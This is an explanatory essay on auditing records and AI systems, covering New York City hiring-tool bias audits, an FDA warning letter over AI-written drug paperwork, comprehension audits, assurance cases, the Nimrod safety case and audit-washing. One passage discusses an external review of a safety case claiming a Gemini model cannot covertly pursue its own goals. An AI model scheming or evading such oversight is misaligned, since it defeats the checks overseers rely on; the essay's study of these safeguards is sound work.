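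Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. The estimate depends on a model of future AI progress that nobody can yet test. An auditor can easily check whether Anthropic kept its promise by comparing the date each model finished training with the date researchers first used it for this work.

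The approval to start training will be the most informative record of the six-week delay. An auditor can use it to judge whether the extra time achieved its purpose if it includes security and alignment results and a standard that the company set before seeing them. If the company starts in January simply because the six weeks are over, the auditor can confirm only that it waited.

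## When the records exist and the answer is still wrong

An auditor can receive every record they request and still reach the wrong answer. Someone may have forged a record, but a genuine one can mislead just as badly if it describes another version of the system or covers only the cases that went well.

| Problem | Example in the housing office | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Written after the fact | Review sheets for three missed weeks, typed the night before the auditor receives them | File metadata, access logs |
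| Out of date | A test from before the office changed its form | Compare the test date with the change log |
| About another version | A report on version 5.0 when version 5.1 is in use | Match the file fingerprints |
| Selected by the organisation | Ten complete review sheets out of 49 | The auditor draws a sample from the full list |
| True but irrelevant | A security certificate, in reply to a question about missed applications | Trace the decision back to the records behind it |
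| Never acted on | A report that the model misses urgent applications in other languages | Look for a resulting change, then re-run the test |

The office had only 49 of the 52 weekly reviews of unmarked applications that its plan required. Suppose the auditor asks about the other three, and the next morning the manager e-mails three review sheets. A file's *metadata*, the details a computer stores about it, usually include when someone created it and last changed it. All three files date from the previous evening and are ten minutes apart, although reading 50 applications takes hours. These dates can be wrong, because copying a file may reset them and people can alter them. The auditor therefore checks the application system's log to see whether anyone opened those 150 applications during those three weeks.

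A late record can be honest. A caseworker may have done the review on paper and typed it up when the auditor asked, in which case the paper notes should still exist. The sheet should give the date of the review and the date someone wrote it up.

The manager also offers ten other review sheets as examples, and all ten are complete. The auditor instead picks 12 of the 49 reviewed weeks at random and finds that in three of them caseworkers had read only 20 of the 50 applications. The manager's ten sheets were accurate but not representative of the other 39.

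An auditor can find irrelevant records by picking a decision and asking what the person responsible read before making it. Suppose the director approved a release after seeing a certificate for the supplier's data security. The certificate is genuine, but the supplier could have earned it even if the model missed half of all urgent applications.

Reports that nobody acted on are easy to overlook because they are often good. If a new test of the current version finds the weakness a report described, the problem remains, even when the office's task list marks it "closed".

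### New York City's hiring audits

Real audits have many of these problems. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main result is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8.

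US regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb, known as the *four-fifths rule*. A lower ratio generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, though it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so publishing a ratio of 0.5 satisfies that duty, and publishing nothing breaks the law even if the ratio is 0.95. Other discrimination laws still apply, so an employer that publishes a low ratio may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue.

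The ratio can also hide a difference in who gets interviewed. For tools that score candidates, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33.

Missing data add more uncertainty. In the first example, suppose the tool also rejected 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where an audit disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, they calculated how low each ratio could be. If all those applicants belonged to the group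 in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They considered that assumption unrealistic, and under a milder one the figure was 28%.

They also found several of the problems in the table above. Some employers or auditors posted a new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one. Some 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the previous year's reports. Without version numbers, the researchers often could not tell whether a tool had changed between audits. Employers may pool their data with other employers', so a company can publish an audit with little or no data on its own applicants.

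In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so the test gave no information about how the tool treats real people. In other audits, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, an error readers could have found with simple arithmetic.

### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as if they were looking for a job. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

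The study could not show that most of the others were breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not apply to them.

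A missing report could therefore mean that the employer doesn't use such a tool, doesn't know about the law, or is still looking for an auditor. The employer might also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or paid for an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, in which an outsider can count only the employers that comply.

The reports that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many of the tools on the market have ratios below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit. Declining could make financial sense for an employer, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could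 cost much more.

The published ratios may therefore be a favourable selection, although the study could not prove it. In a larger and later collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two figures are not directly comparable because each audit contains many ratios.

### The audit of the enforcers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff had made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko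 and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had received very few complaints, but this was poor evidence that employers were complying, because most of the test calls had not reached it.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it did not use the workbook or consult the office.

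The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

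The published records are too incomplete to show whether hiring in New York has become fairer or less fair since 2023, or how the law has affected it. The law may have led some employers to drop biased tools, and one told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city.

### Paperwork written by AI

Auditors have had some reason to trust a complete and consistent file because producing one took a fair amount of work. AI systems can now write such a file in minutes, so its completeness is much weaker evidence that anyone did the work it describes.

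*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a US Food and Drug Administration warning letter dated 2 April, describes such a case. Purolea, a Michigan company, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. Its owner told inspectors that the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each product. The company had not adequately reviewed these documents.

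The company had also skipped *process validation*, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The law requires this before a company distributes a drug. When the inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that the company had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

Manufacturing Chemist, a trade magazine, reported that this was believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes and relied on its suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. The letter does not identify an error in any particular AI-written document, so it is better evidence that the company did not understand its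 duties than of how often AI makes mistakes in such paperwork.

The FDA lets companies draft documents with AI but requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear them. An auditor can check for a signature, but a person can sign a document without reading it, so the auditor also needs to see the raw results behind the document and talk to whoever signed it.

### Asking people to explain their work

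*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a formal version of that conversation for frontier developers, where AI now writes most of the code. In a *comprehension audit*, the people responsible for a piece of work must show that they understand it.

The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and study it before telling the team. They call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. The team may use AI to find and display files during the meeting but not to answer questions. At least one person on the team must be able to give an adequate answer about each important aspect of the design, code and process. The team doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can.

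The auditors try to establish what the team understood when it approved the work, so people must disclose anything they learned afterwards. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

A company would not have to audit everything. If a quarter of a team's work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

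Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects to find out whether people are paying less attention to code. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. The decline suggests less careful review, but reviewers may also have less to say about each line when changes are longer.

The same approach would work in the housing office. The auditor could ask the manager who signed the monitoring plan why caseworkers read 50 unmarked applications a week, and how far the model's sensitivity could fall before that sample showed it. A manager who understood the plan would know that 50 is too few to detect a gradual decline, but one who had signed an AI-written plan without thinking about it would probably have no answer.

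Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier developer, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access, and nervous people may explain their work badly. A team can understand its work thoroughly and still be wrong, so auditors would have to test the system as well.

### An assurance case for the housing-aid model

A written argument can also show whether people understand why their records matter. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It has a *claim*, *evidence*, and an *argument* that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a *safety case*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) says that industries such as rail, nuclear power, and oil and gas use them.

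Most checklists leave out the argument. The housing office could truthfully tick "yes" for having tested its model on each language group, even though the model found only 77.5% of urgent applications in languages other than English.

A short assurance case for using the new version on English applications could begin like this:

The claim is that, until 31 December, the office can use the new version to order applications in English without leaving more than one in ten urgent ones in the ordinary queue. The argument is that this is true if the model finds at least 90% of these urgent applications now, if staff would notice a decline, and if they could stop the model and still find 90% by hand.

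Each part of the argument then becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. The last column lists reasons the claim might be wrong.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 90% of urgent applications in English | It found 153 of 160 in the release test, with a lower bound of 91.2% | Caseworkers decided which cases were urgent, and they had overlooked 15 of 60 households that soon lost their homes |
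| Staff would notice a decline | Caseworkers read 50 unmarked applications a week | The sample is too small to reveal a gradual decline |
| Staff could stop the model and still find 90% by hand | None yet | Nobody has tested sorting by eviction date on past applications |

The third claim has no evidence and the second has little, so the case does not yet support using the model. The director can see what is missing and ask for a larger sample and a test of the fallback. Checklist entries like "monitoring plan: yes" and "fallback plan: yes" would have hidden both gaps.

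An assurance case takes longer to write than a checklist, so the office could keep a checklist for standard items such as dates and signatures and write an assurance case only for the decision to release.

### The Nimrod safety case

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't, a tendency called *confirmation bias*. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

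The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

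The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to inquiry extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case also left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. An auditor who knew nothing about aircraft but counted those entries would have had good reason to question the safety case's conclusion.

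In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The inquiry had recommended calling safety cases "Risk Cases" instead. A new name might remind authors to look for danger, but they could still write a risk case to justify a decision they had already made.

Hawkins proposes a more practical remedy. At each step, the people writing a safety case record how the argument could be wrong, then answer the challenge, change the system or plan how to watch for the problem. Independent reviewers examine the result. In an example about an insulin pump, checking whether the list of hazards is complete reveals that it omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials. The example illustrates the method but does not test whether it makes safety cases more accurate.

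Some evidence suggests that independent review helps. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They found that it did not define "severe harm", and they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when deciding to release the model.

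The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the safety case's assumption that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. One is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, though nobody had hidden anything. This weakens one of the main steps in the argument, but it does not show that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers found important gaps with about four months of one person's work, but one review cannot establish how often outside reviewers find such gaps.

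Independence alone is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that authors can list superficial doubts that make a case look more rigorous than it is. The housing office could, for example, list "the model may stop during a power cut", answer "we have a generator", and never mention the 15 households that caseworkers overlooked. The paper recommends recording why the authors included or dismissed each doubt, so that a reviewer can check their reasoning.

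### Audit-washing

Critics use the term *audit-washing* for audits that make a company look responsible without showing that it is. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives false assurance and can excuse the harm it was meant to reduce.

Some of the New York audits fit this description. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the published audit. Another audit, which used only test data, gave a tool a green "clear" rating for every result. A job applicant who read either document would have good reason to feel reassured, with little way to tell that the reassurance was unwarranted.

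Even a critical audit can change little. In 2018, Facebook commissioned an audit of its civil rights record. In the final report, published in July 2020, the auditors called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all. The German Marshall Fund concludes that the auditors were independent but had no benchmark or mechanism to enforce change.

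The best defence of imperfect audits is that they leave records other people can use. Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union collected the audits that New York employers had published, including the poor ones. The city reviewed 32 companies from those collections, and the Comptroller then used the same companies to show how much the city had missed. Nobody could have made that comparison without the published audits. Facebook's report also became useful in 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents and critics could point out that auditors had warned the company about many of the same problems a year earlier.

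Even with this defence, the people an audit misleads may be harmed long before anyone finds the fault, and in New York the city still declined to investigate all the potential violations. The defence also depends on the record surviving. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared from its website before they had saved a proper copy. They recommend that companies submit audits to a public archive, keep old versions online, and identify the version of the tool and the dates of the data.

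The record must also be detailed enough for a critic to check. If the housing office published only "92% of urgent applications found", a tenants' group could do little with it. If the office also published the counts for each language, the model version and a list of the applications it left out, the group could work out that the model had missed nine of the 40 urgent applications in languages other than English, even if the office's auditor never mentioned it.
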